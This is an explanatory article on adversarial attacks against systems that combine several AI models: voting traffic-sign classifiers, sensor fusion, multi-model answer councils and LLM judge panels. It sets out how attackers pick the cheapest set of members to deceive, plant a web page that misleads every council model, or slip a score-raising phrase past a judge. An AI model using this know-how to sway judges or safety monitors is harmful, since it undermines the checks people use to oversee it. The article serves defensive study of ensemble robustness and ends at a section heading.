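# Attacks that fool some AI systems and not others, and what they mean for systems that rely on agreement

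## How AI systems are combined, and what it means to fool only some of them

Many artificial intelligence (AI) systems use several models for the same task and act on what those models agree on. A car may run more than one image classifier on the same camera frame, or check the camera against a laser scanner. An office assistant may put a user's question to models from two companies and show where the answers match. Developers usually combine models for accuracy, because when models make different mistakes, one may be right where another is wrong. They also do it for security, because an input built to fool one model may not fool another. But an attacker who knows about the group can plan for it, and may need to fool only some of its members.

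Traffic signs give a simple case. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, combined three image classifiers of different design, called AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0. All three label the same picture, and under the simplest voting scheme the system adopts a label only when more than half of the classifiers chose it. Now suppose that somebody puts a sticker on a "Speed Limit 20" sign, and that the sticker makes AlexNet and VGG16 output "Speed Limit 70" while EfficientNetB0 still outputs 20. The system reports 70, and nothing in the vote marks the outvoted classifier as the one that was right. If the sticker had pushed the two classifiers into different errors, say 70 and 50, no label would have had a majority and the system would have given no output at all. Either result could suit an attacker. (The sticker is imaginary,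 since Gao and colleagues altered image files and not real signs. The confusion of 20 with 70 is not: it turned up often in their tests on ordinary pictures.)

### Adversarial examples, access and transfer

The doctored sign is an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The definition has to limit the alteration, because an attacker who could change anything might paint over the 20 and write 70, and a classifier that then read 70 would be correct. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal version, which uses a measure D of how far apart two inputs are and a small limit ε. An altered version x′ of an ordinary input x is an adversarial example if D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the model misclassifies x′. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel,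 so ε caps how much each pixel may change. The definition assumes that a change this small cannot alter what the picture shows, so any new label must be the model's error.

Other settings need different limits on what an attacker can change. An attacker can change a malicious program as much as they like, provided it still does its harm. A sticker on a sign can completely recolour the part it covers, but not the rest. Carlini and colleagues concede that the pixel budget is a poor match for real threats. They defend it because researchers can measure it, and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

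The damage an attack does depends heavily on how hard the attacker searches within the budget. Gao and colleagues tried two standard methods with the same cap of 0.03. A one-step method lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on one set of traffic signs from 98.16% to 97.32%, while a method that takes ten smaller steps lowered it to 55.47%. Tested with only the one-step method, the classifier would have seemed nearly immune. This is why Carlini and colleagues put little weight on a defence that has faced only ready-made attacks, and ask for attacks adapted to that defence. For a group of models, that means testing against an attacker who knows that the group exists and how it reaches its decisions.

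Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate how each small change to the input will shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not have the parameters and can at most send inputs and look at the answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adds intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. Security researchers generally judge a defence by the white-box case, following an old principle from cryptography that one should not count on a design staying secret. *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) supports this principle by showing that ordinary queries alone were enough to recover unpublished details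 of how GPT, Claude and other commercial models prepare images for processing.

Black-box attacks are practical largely because of transfer, the tendency of an input crafted against one model to deceive another. The attacker builds the adversarial example against a stand-in model of their own, then tries it on the target. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) reports that an image that fools one network can fool another "with a certain success rate", and describes confirming the effect by driving a real car past doctored signs.

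That success rate can be very low. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested printed stickers on four recent production cars, and only 2 of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car worked. In one of those two, the sticker hid a stop sign from the car in all three runs, but the same sticker failed in all three runs with another car. These were only a few runs, at 5 miles per hour in good light. The partial transfer was accidental, but an attacker might want to produce it on purpose.

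### Ways of combining systems

In **parallel voting**, every member receives the same input and works alone, and a rule combines the outputs into one decision. The three sign classifiers are an example from research. A consumer product with a similar layout is Model Council, which the search company Perplexity launched on 5 February 2026 for subscribers to its Max plan. According to AiNews' *Perplexity launches Model Council to cross validate AI answers across top models*, each query goes to three models at once (at launch, for example, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0). Another model, the synthesizer, then compares the answers, resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single reply.

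Microsoft followed in March with its own Model Council, in the Researcher agent of its Copilot assistant. According to *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, a post on the company's blog (gauravanand, 2026), an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model each write a complete report, and a judge model summarises where the reports agree and differ. Microsoft's help page describes the feature as part of an early-access programme. Users keep both full reports and can choose between them, so Microsoft leaves users to resolve any conflict, whereas Perplexity has a model try to resolve it first.

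Neither product counts votes, but both present agreement as a reason for confidence. Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust* states the selling point: "When multiple AI models agree, trust increases." Agreement is a fair reason for confidence when errors are accidental and the models do not all make the same ones. It is a weaker reason if someone has planted a misleading web page and every model in the council has read it.

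In **serial screening**, the members run in sequence, and each can reject what the previous one accepted. *Rogue Signs* (2018) attacks a traffic-sign reader that works this way. A detector picks out patches of video that might be signs, and a classifier then decides whether each patch is a sign. High confidence and a label that stays the same from frame to frame make a patch more likely to be accepted, and the study's doctored logos and invented signs did well on both. In one case, the classifier labelled a made-up sign reading "Hello, World" as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0. The screening stage was supposed to reject things that are not signs, but it rated what the attack produced as more sign-like than the original.

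A gentler form of serial checking, in which the reviewer revises a draft instead of rejecting it, is already in wide use. In Critique, another feature of Microsoft's Researcher, one model drafts a report and a second reviews it for weak sources, gaps and unsupported claims, then produces an improved version. gauravanand reports that Critique scored 7.0 points above the best earlier system on a benchmark of 100 research tasks, and improved on Researcher's single-model mode in both factual accuracy and presentation. The result is good evidence that a second model catches a first model's mistakes, but the tasks came from ordinary use, so it doesn't show how the pair would handle a document written to fool both.

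A third approach is to **merge data** before there is any decision to vote on. Self-driving vehicles, the main example, combine data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) into one estimate of the scene, a process called sensor fusion. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, distinguishes two versions. Early fusion joins the raw data, or features extracted from it, before the system identifies any objects. Late fusion identifies objects separately from each sensor's data and then matches up the results. An attacker facing late fusion must still deal with separate results that can contradict each other, as in a vote, whereas early fusion may leave no separate results to compare.

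The remaining arrangement is **discussion followed by a vote**, which suits language models because they can read each other's answers. Each model answers a question independently, reads the other answers, criticises and revises them, and then votes. Microsoft's Council doesn't include these steps, since each of its models writes a standalone report. In a comment on gauravanand's post, a developer using the name Alezandru argued for adding them and described trying this in a system called EAN AgentOS. A blog comment is weak evidence of deployment, and most of what researchers know about such panels comes from experiments. Discussion also gives an attacker a new opportunity, because a deceived model may persuade the others.

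### Decision rules

However the members are arranged, the system needs a rule for combining their outputs into one decision. The most familiar rule is the majority vote. Unanimity is stricter, because the system acts only if every member agrees. Under a single-alarm rule, one objection is enough to stop the action. Unanimity and single-alarm are often the same rule described in two ways. For example, if a serial filter admits a file only when every stage accepts it, any one stage can block the file. An attacker who wants the file admitted has to get it past every stage, while an attacker who wants it blocked needs only one stage to reject it.

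A weighted vote counts some classifiers' votes more than others. Gao and colleagues set the weights with safety in mind, by estimating how likely each classifier was to make each kind of mistake and how severe the result would be on the road. They also tried soft voting, which adds up the probabilities that the classifiers assign to each label, so more confident classifiers have more influence. On unaltered pictures, the weighted vote had the same accuracy, safety score and numbers of serious mistakes as EfficientNetB0 alone in both datasets. That suggests the weights were lopsided enough for one classifier to outvote the other two together. If so, an attacker would have needed to deceive only that classifier.

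Rules also need a fallback for when the system's members disagree. The system might stop, reject the input or ask a person. The majority rule for traffic signs returns no output, so another part of the car has to handle the unidentified sign.

### Selective, joint and insider attacks

A selective attack aims to deceive chosen members of a group while the others go on answering correctly. An early version had a military purpose. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Friend-safe evasion attack*, wanted images that an enemy's classifier would get wrong and a friendly classifier would get right. Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, then wrote the general problem down. There are N classifiers, and an input x₀ whose true label is u₀. The attacker picks a wrong label uₐ and looks for the smallest change δ such that

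- the first n classifiers give the wrong label: fᵢ(x₀ + δ) = uₐ for i = 1, …, n;
- the others still give the right one: fᵢ(x₀ + δ) = u₀ for i = n + 1, …, N.

If n equals N, the formula describes a joint attack, which is meant to fool every member with the same input. Each classifier adds a condition that δ must meet, and extra conditions can never make the smallest sufficient change smaller. Fooling several classifiers at once therefore takes at least as large a change as fooling any one of them. This gives groups some built-in advantage, but the change may still be too small for anyone to notice.

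Transfer helps a joint attack, but it spoils a selective attack if the change also deceives a member that was supposed to stay right. Often the attacker will not care whether any members stay right. Whoever put the sticker on the speed-limit sign would have been just as happy if the third classifier had also read 70. Sparing some members matters when the attacker wants to stall the decision by causing disagreement, or to hurt one model in particular. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) studied the second case in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*. They looked for ways to reword exam questions so that one language model, which had answered the original correctly, would fail while rival models still answered correctly. Anyone who could do this reliably could move a competitor down a public ranking. Hu and colleagues report a similar effect with single images that manipulate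 one commercial-style model and are harmless to another.

Joint attacks are the greater worry for vehicles, which have several sensors so that they do not all fail together. In their survey of attacks on vehicles, Khan and colleagues describe physical objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time. They also simulated their own attack, which combines infrared laser light with false LiDAR signals to create a phantom obstacle. Vassilev and colleagues give a similar warning about models that take in both images and text. They report that some studies find the second type of data adds resilience, while others find that an attacker can target both types at once.

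In an insider attack, the attacker takes control of a member and so has no need to deceive it. Someone might alter a model's parameters, or a supplier might insert malicious code into a model before delivering it. A classifier deceived by a doctored sign still reads the next sign correctly, whereas a captured classifier can go wrong whenever the attacker chooses, even on unaltered signs. The two attacks need different defences, since checking suppliers does not protect against doctored signs. But both result in wrong votes, so a mathematical guarantee that allows for captured members also covers deceived ones, as long as there are few enough of them.

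People disagree about whether requiring agreement among models makes a system harder to attack. Supporters of redundancy say it does, because models of different designs tend to fail on different inputs, and it is harder to find an input that deceives several of them at once. Critics reply that an attacker needs to deceive only as many models as the decision rule requires, and that models often share weaknesses. A third group would trust agreement only up to a fixed number of deceived models, which the designer can prove the system tolerates.

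## The case for redundancy: different models are harder to fool together

The case for redundancy is older than machine learning. Engineers protect hardware by installing spares, because two identical pumps rarely wear out at the same time. Identical copies of a program don't give this protection, because an input that triggers a bug in one copy triggers it in all of them. In 1977, Avizienis and Chen proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which several teams independently write programs to the same specification and the system compares or votes on the results. A bug in one program then does no harm as long as most of the others lack it.

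The method still works when AI systems write the programs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 48 versions, each run on the same million inputs. A single version failed on 387 inputs on average, while a majority vote among three versions failed on 131. The versions' failures were not independent, and voting helped anyway. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 68% never failed, against 56% of the single versions. (Most of those groups had at least two flawless members and so could not lose a vote, but 1,548 of them did not.)

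### Different models and different inputs

Machida's *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (2019) applied the idea to trained models, giving adversarial examples as one reason. Machida distinguished two sources of diversity. Model diversity comes from using different algorithms, designs or training data. Input diversity comes from showing the models different views of the same thing, such as pictures from two cameras at different angles. A model that misreads a sign from one angle may read it correctly from the other. The traffic-sign vote by Gao, Machida and colleagues builds on this work. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends taking model diversity as far as combining a neural network with a decision tree and a rule-based system.

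Machida measured each kind of diversity with one number:

- α is the overlap between two models' errors. It is the number of inputs that both get wrong, divided by the number that the more accurate model gets wrong.
- β is the probability that a model gets a second view wrong, given that it got the first view wrong.

Suppose a system fails only when both of its outputs are wrong, and the more accurate model errs with probability f. Two models looking at one input then fail with probability α × f, where α is the fraction of the more accurate model's errors on which the other model also errs. One model looking at two inputs fails with probability β × f, where β is the fraction of its errors on one input that come with an error on the other. If each model errs 20% of the time, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the failure rate falls to 10% with two models, 8% with two inputs, and about 6% with both.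 These figures overstate the benefit of redundancy, because when two outputs differ, the system still has to work out which one is right.

In *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, Machida then tested how much real models' errors overlap, using pictures of 10,000 handwritten digits and about 2,500 Belgian traffic signs. Machida measured coverage, the share of pictures that at least one model got right, and certainty, the share that every model got right. The table gives both as percentages.

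| Versions compared | Digits: coverage | Digits: certainty | Signs: coverage | Signs: certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neural network | 98.91 | 98.91 | 94.84 | 94.84 |
| Three different algorithms | 99.34 | 95.61 | 96.59 | 80.91 |
| Three network designs | 99.71 | 97.66 | 97.46 | 87.26 |
| One network, four versions of each picture | 99.57 | 90.27 | 96.55 | 65.83 |

Every kind of diversity raised coverage, meaning that another version correctly read some pictures that the main network misread. But every kind also lowered certainty. With three algorithms, at least one was wrong on almost a fifth of ordinary traffic signs. The worst case was stop signs, of which the test set had only 45. When the pictures were shifted, rotated and given added noise, the network read only 13 stop signs correctly in all four versions, and coverage did not improve. These models are old and small, but *Reliability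 Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) still uses the two measures, extending them from whole pictures to individual objects within a picture.

### The mathematics of voting

The classic argument for majority voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a jury choosing between a right and a wrong verdict. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors err independently, then the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the jury and approaches 1.

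The same calculation applies to an attack on a group of models. Suppose that an altered input fools each model with probability 0.2, and that fooling one model makes it no more likely to fool another. The probability that it fools a majority is then:

- for three models, 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104;
- for five models, 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058.

Three models roughly halve the attacker's chances, and five cut them by more than two thirds. Forcing a particular wrong answer is even harder, because the deceived models must all make the same mistake. However, voting only helps if the attack usually fails against each model. Condorcet's result also works in reverse, so an attack that fools each model with probability 0.6 fools a majority of three with probability 0.648 and a majority of five with probability 0.683.

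Real models can do much worse than the independence formula predicts, even when nobody is attacking them. For Machida's three digit-reading algorithms, the formula predicts that a majority vote will be right 99.85% of the time. The vote was actually right 98.07% of the time, which is worse than the best model alone. It corrected 20 digits that only the best model had misread, but it spoiled 104 that only the best model had read correctly. Machida's general condition is that a vote among three models beats the best one only if it corrects that model's wrong answers more often than it overturns its right ones.

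*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a useful measure of this shortfall. It takes the vote's gain in reliability over the average member and divides it by the gain expected if members failed independently. For Machida's digits, the result is a little under a fifth.

A more recent theorem deals with attacks directly. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study "Rashomon sets", which are collections of models that are almost equally accurate at a task but may reach their answers in different ways. They consider a majority vote among an odd number k of such models, under an attack that fools each one with probability at most p, where p is below one half. If the models fail independently, the probability that the attack fools the majority is at most

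(2√(p(1 − p)))ᵏ.

For p = 0.2, the bound is 0.8ᵏ, which falls below 1% at 21 models. The bound is loose for small groups, giving 0.51 for three models when the exact answer is 0.104, but it shows that the attacker's chances shrink exponentially as the group grows.

Hsu and colleagues then relax the assumption of independence and allow the failures of any two models to have a correlation of up to ρ. The new bound no longer falls to zero. As the group grows, it levels off at

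ρp(1 − p) / (ρp(1 − p) + (½ − p)²).

With p still at 0.2, a correlation of 0.05 gives a floor of about 8%. At a correlation of about 0.14, the floor reaches 20%, which is the attacker's chance against a single model. Above that, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any number of models is safer than one. A real vote might still do better, since the theorem gives only an upper limit on the attacker's chance. The strong version of the result requires models whose failures are close to uncorrelated, and different designs alone don't ensure that.

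Hsu and colleagues also found experimental evidence that diversity matters. On six datasets, they attacked the best decision tree and tried the same altered inputs on roughly 100,000 to 1.5 million other trees of similar accuracy. Trees whose ordinary predictions differed more from those of the attacked tree tended to resist the attack better, with a rank correlation above 0.7 on four of the six datasets.

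This is good evidence that diversity limits transfer, though the main test attacked only one tree at a time. Hsu and colleagues argue that attacking many trees together should be harder, because the search takes a lot of computation and an input that fools enough diverse models at once may not exist. They also report that the defence remained workable in a further experiment that attacked several trees.

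### Disagreement as an alarm

Redundancy can also help when no majority is right. If two models give the same picture different labels, at least one is wrong, and the system can refuse to act even if it cannot tell which label, if either, is correct. Machida concluded that diverse models are mainly useful for detecting errors in this way. To avoid detection, an attacker has to make the models give the same wrong label.

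Wei and Liu argue in *Robust Deep Learning Ensemble against Deception* (2020) that different models rarely make the same wrong choice. In one example, an attack made the protected model label a horse as a bird. Five other models labelled the same altered picture as bird, horse, deer, frog and deer. Most of these labels were wrong, but they varied enough for the system to recognise the picture as suspicious.

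Wei and Liu measured the effect with eleven attacks on small colour photographs, aiming each attack at the protected model alone. On average, the attacks carried over to any one of the other models 13% to 16% of the time. They carried over to the most diverse team, which included the protected model, only about 5% of the time. But a simple one-step attack got past the team 23.5% of the time.

A developer can train models to disagree instead of relying on them to do so by chance. In *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017) trained five small networks together to label clean pictures correctly and to disagree about copies of those pictures with random noise added. In use, each network ranks the possible labels, giving 0 to the most likely, 1 to the next and so on. The system adds up the ranks for each label, so a label that all five networks put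 first scores 0. If every label's total is above a set threshold, the system rejects the picture.

Bagnall and colleagues' networks rejected 99.8% of colour photographs altered by a one-step attack, 68.1% of those altered by a slower attack that searches for a confident wrong answer, and 42.6% of those altered by an attack that looks for the smallest sufficient change. They rejected only 4.6% of clean photographs, but 39.2% of photographs with harmless random noise, which is a serious problem for any camera that has to work in poor light.

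Bagnall and colleagues then tested attacks that tried to fool the networks and make them agree at the same time. For one attack that works in many small steps, this lowered the detection rate from 48.8% to 27.1%. The change helped the attacker less than it might seem, because more of the accepted pictures now kept their correct label. The alarm made attacks harder, but with either version of this attack, a white-box attacker could still get about half of the altered photographs past it with a wrong label.

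### Panels of language models

With language models, the usual argument for redundancy concerns bias. Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others, and a model used as a judge tends to favour its own answers. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) replaced the single judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They had each model score the answers without seeing the others' scores, then combined the scores by voting or averaging.

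The panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 was a much larger model. On one set of questions, the panel's agreement was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The panel was also more even-handed. The gap between its scores and the human scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across the models it graded, compared with 6.1 when GPT-3.5 was the only judge. GPT-4 cost seven to eight times as much to run as the panel.

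Some of this advantage came from the way Verga and colleagues instructed GPT-4. When they told it not to overthink the task, its agreement with the human graders rose to 0.725. Haiku alone also did slightly better than the panel on one of the three sets of questions. These models are now well out of date, but the reason for using a varied panel doesn't depend on how capable its members are. If each model has its own quirks, pooling the scores dilutes them.

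The same arithmetic should apply to a deliberate attack. Suppose a phrase in an answer makes one judge raise the answer's score from 1 to 5, while the other two ignore the phrase. The average of the three scores rises by only 1.33 points. This advantage over a single judge depends on the other two ignoring the phrase. Verga and colleagues tested the panel for bias but did not attack it.

### Accidents and adversaries

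Voting, alarms and panels all rely on models failing more or less independently on the inputs an attacker sends. Most of the evidence for this comes from other kinds of input. Some comes from ordinary inputs, such as Machida's digits or the questions Verga and colleagues used, and much of the rest comes from attacks aimed at one model by someone who ignored the others.

In Machida's test, all three algorithms misread the same 66 digits out of 10,000. On ordinary digits, then, the three will be wrong together 0.66% of the time, which a designer may find acceptable. But an attacker can find one of the 66 and send it every time, or alter some other digit until all three algorithms misread it. The rate of shared errors on ordinary inputs doesn't measure how easily an attacker can find or create one.

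The probability of 0.2 in the voting calculation has the same weakness. It might be accurate for an attack built against an unrelated model, but an attacker who can test an input against every member will keep changing it until enough of them fail. The failures are then no longer independent, because the attacker chose the input to make the members fail together. Wei and Liu's system stopped 96.2% of attacks by someone who knew only the protected model, but none by someone who knew every model in the group.

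## The case against relying on agreement: the attacker needs only the deciding votes

Critics of redundancy rarely deny that it helps with accidents, but they object that an attacker chooses the input. Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* compares security engineering to programming a machine whose answers are wrong "at the most inconvenient possible moment". The paper is about cryptographic protocols, but the comparison also fits a group of models under attack.

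### Similar members and different members

Sceptics argue that if the members of a group are alike, one input fools them all, and that if they differ, the attacker can look for the members that are easiest to fool.

The point about similar members is an old one in computer security. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, call it the main objection to trusting redundancy, since anyone who can defeat one system can easily defeat two copies of it. They don't accept this as a general rule, and they give the example of the internet's address system, which has thirteen root servers and needs only one of them to keep working. Guessing a separate password for each server takes about 13 times the effort of guessing one, but using a back door common to all the servers takes hardly more effort than attacking one. If a single corrupted server can subvert the rest,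 the other twelve give no protection.

The point about different members comes from work on systems that check both a face and a fingerprint. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010) argued in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* that such a system has more points to attack and that faking one trait may be enough, although many people had assumed that an intruder would have to fake both.

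Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, measured the effect using match scores from 517 people. The system they tested merges face and fingerprint scores into one, so a good fingerprint match can make up for a poor face match. They set it to accept 1% of impostors, then simulated impostors who showed their own face along with an imperfect copy of someone else's fingerprint. In one version of the system, more than half of these impostors were accepted once the fake moved the fingerprint scores 15% of the way from an impostor's to a genuine user's. Fake faces were less effective, but good enough ones still got more than 10% of impostors accepted.

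These fakes were simulated. Biggio, Akhtar and colleagues (2012), in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, used real ones and confirmed that faking a single trait can be enough. They also found that assuming a perfect fake, as earlier studies had done, can be too pessimistic.

Khan and colleagues showed that selective attacks can work even on image classifiers that differ only in their random starting values. An attacker can therefore pick among members that share the same design. Combining different defences does not reliably stop attacks either. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied three defences that each combined several weaker ones, and an attacker who planned for the combination beat all three with small changes to the input.

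### Counting the deciding votes

The number of members an attacker must deceive depends on the decision rule. Suppose n members vote to accept or reject something, and the system accepts if at least k vote to accept. Suppose also that every member votes correctly unless the attacker deceives it.

- To force a wrong acceptance, the attacker starts with no votes to accept and needs k. That takes k deceived members.
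- To block a right acceptance, the attacker starts with n votes to accept and must leave no more than k − 1. That takes n − (k − 1), or n − k + 1, deceived members.

A deciding subset is a set of members where fooling them all is enough to change or block the decision. The counts for five members are as follows.

| Votes needed to accept | Members to deceive to force a wrong acceptance | Possible choices of members | Members to deceive to block a right acceptance | Possible choices of members |
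|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any one member) | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 (majority) | 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 5 (unanimity) | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Unanimity is the hardest rule for an attacker to force and the easiest to block. In a system with n members, the number an attacker must fool to force a decision and the number needed to block one always add up to n + 1. With n fixed, a designer can only make one attack harder by making the other easier, so the right setting depends on which mistake is worse. A door lock can reasonably require unanimity, since wrongly refusing entry is usually just a nuisance. Unanimity is riskier for a car that moves only when every member agrees that the road is clear, because one deceived member could strand it in traffic.

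With more than two possible answers, forcing a wrong decision can be harder than blocking the right one, even when both take the same number of votes. The majority rule in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) rejects an input if no label gets more than half the votes. Under this rule, mistakes spread across different wrong labels are enough to block the right label but not to force a wrong one, as with the doctored speed-limit sign.

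The counts also make the defence look stronger than it is, because they assume that every other member is right. In Machida's tests, almost a fifth of ordinary traffic signs were misread by at least one of three algorithms. If one algorithm already misreads a sign, an attacker needs to deceive only one more to deny the correct label a majority.

Weighting the votes also changes which members the attacker must deceive. Suppose that members A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that a label needs a total of more than 0.5. Deceiving A is enough to prevent a decision, because B and C total exactly 0.5. Without deceiving A, the attacker would have to deceive both B and C to prevent one. To force a wrong label, the attacker must deceive A and one of the others. If A's weight were even slightly above 0.5, A alone would settle every decision, as EfficientNetB0 may have done in the weighted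 vote on traffic signs.

### The cheapest deciding subset

Some members are harder to deceive than others, so the number of victims is only part of the cost. Let c(S) be the size of the smallest change to an input that deceives every member of a set S at once. The attacker's problem is then to find

the minimum of c(S) over all deciding subsets S.

Unlike in a selective attack, the attacker doesn't settle on the victims beforehand.

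For example, suppose a system takes a majority vote among three classifiers, A, B and C. Fooling A and B together takes a change of 0.05, fooling A and C takes 0.02, and fooling B and C takes 0.08. The attacker therefore needs a change of only 0.02. Making B harder to fool would not raise that figure, because the attacker can ignore B. The average over the three pairs, 0.05, overstates the change the attacker needs.

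Systems that add up scores instead of counting votes also have deciding subsets. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) identified these subsets for linear classifiers that choose between two labels, where each classifier's score shows which label it favours and how strongly. The combined classifier is wrong exactly when the weighted scores of some subset favour the wrong label and outweigh those of all the others, so they conclude that an ensemble is "only as good as its weakest weighted majority".

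A weighted majority in this sense need not include most of the members. With equal weights, one classifier that favours the wrong label by 0.9 outweighs two that favour the right label by 0.3 and 0.4. The fake fingerprints worked similarly. Counting votes instead of adding scores limits each member's influence, which may help explain why *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) reports better results from majority voting.

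Average reliability figures can't reveal this minimum. Littlewood and Strigini's analysis of two intrusion detectors, A and B, shows why. Let P(x) be the probability that the next attack is x, and let θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) be the probabilities that each detector misses it. If Q_A and Q_B are the detectors' average miss rates, then

P(both miss) = Σ P(x) θ_A(x) θ_B(x) = Q_A Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance term is positive when the detectors tend to miss the same attacks, and zero when their misses are unrelated.

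Suppose there are 100 equally common kinds of attack. Each of two detectors always misses ten kinds and always catches the rest, and only one kind gets past both. Each detector then misses 10% of attacks and both miss 1%, exactly as independence predicts. But attackers control P(x), the probability of each kind of attack. As with the 66 digits that all of Machida's algorithms misread, someone who finds the shared blind spot can use it every time, raising the rate at which both detectors fail from 1% to 100%. Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors by type of attack instead of averaging over a mixture. This helps if one of the types is narrow enough to expose the blind spot.

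The encouraging theorem by Hsu and colleagues is also about averages, since it starts from the probability, taken over inputs, that an attack fools each model. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models that label content as safe or unsafe. For every pair of judges tested, both wrongly changed their verdicts in less than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. This is a fair reason to expect that a panel of better judges would make fewer mistakes than any one of them. But an attacker would still look for the cases that fool both judges, however few there are.

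A guarantee against attack has to cover every allowed input. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if more than half of the models give the right answer under every allowed alteration of an input, no allowed alteration can change the majority's answer. It also proves a version of Condorcet's result, which gives no such guarantee.

### What the defenders reply

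Defenders have reasonable replies, but how much each is worth depends on measurements of the particular system.

Adding members can raise the minimum number an attacker must deceive. Under majority rule, going from three members to five raises it from two to three. Adding just one member is less useful, because with four members an attacker needs three to force a wrong decision but still only two to block a right one. Extra members can even make the system easier to attack. If two newcomers fall for anything that fools existing member C, then fooling C gives the attacker three votes out of five, a majority, instead of one out of three.

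*ATHENA* (2020) offers some evidence for large groups. It combines many classifiers, each trained on pictures transformed in a different way. Two or three transformations were rarely enough to deal with every kind of attack, but larger and more varied sets could make up for one another's weaknesses. It is hard to know, though, when a group has been tested against a serious enough attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried to test them against tailored attacks. A successful attack shows how much effort is enough to fool a group, but a failed one doesn't show that more is needed, since someone else may search better.

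In some systems, engineers can calculate how much security the extra members add. In *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016) studied a motor controller that receives sensor readings over three encrypted channels and takes a two-out-of-three vote. An attacker who finds a key shared by all the channels controls all three, but if the keys differ, the attacker has to find two. Using different keys multiplies the effort needed for a 2% chance of success by ten and for a 20% chance by about three, but only doubles the effort needed to be certain of success. Different keys therefore strengthen a system that is already fairly secure but do little for a weak one.

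Gashi and colleagues also considered secret flaws in the encryption products themselves. Suppose there are five products and one is flawed. A designer who picks one at random for all three channels has a 20% chance of building a system that an attacker can control. With three different products the chance is zero, because the attacker would need two flawed channels. But an attacker who only wants to read the data needs just one flawed channel, and the risk of that rises from 20% to 60%. If three of the five products are flawed, using different products also raises the risk of losing control, from 60% to 70%. The benefit depends on how common the flaws are, which the designer usually doesn't know.

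Another reply is that an adversarial example has to fool every member of a deciding subset with the same change, whereas someone looking for keys can break one channel and then move on to the next. Three classifiers might each be easy to fool separately even if no small change fools any two of them at once.

Perdomo and Singer confirm that groups can be built so that no change within a given limit fools every member. They also prove that finding the best attack is NP-hard when the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. But most systems have only a few members, and they show that the best attack on a small, fixed number of linear classifiers can be computed efficiently. The hardness result also concerns worst cases, which an attacker may never encounter.

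It is also unclear how much larger a change must be to fool an extra member. In Khan and colleagues' tests on four digit classifiers, the average change got smaller as the number of classifiers fooled rose. They suggest that their search was not finding the smallest changes. Each attack also had to keep the remaining classifiers right, so fooling one classifier meant meeting as many conditions as fooling all four. An attacker who only wants to swing a vote doesn't have to keep any classifier right, so these measurements don't show how large a change that attack would need.

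Defenders also point out that **attackers rarely know every member**. Perdomo and Singer assume that they do, partly because developers often use ready-made models that anyone can download. A real attacker may know less, and Wei and Liu's system stopped nearly every attack by someone who knew only one of its models. But an attacker only needs to know enough members to make up a deciding subset, and one member is enough to stall a system that requires unanimity.

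How long the rest stay secret depends on the product. Gashi and colleagues assume that secrecy won't protect their motor controller, since an attacker could buy one and study it in a laboratory. An attacker could do the same with a car's perception system. The models behind an online service are harder to examine, so an attacker has to rely on queries and on attacks that transfer from other models.

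## The case for a stated limit: trust agreement only up to a proven number of deceived members

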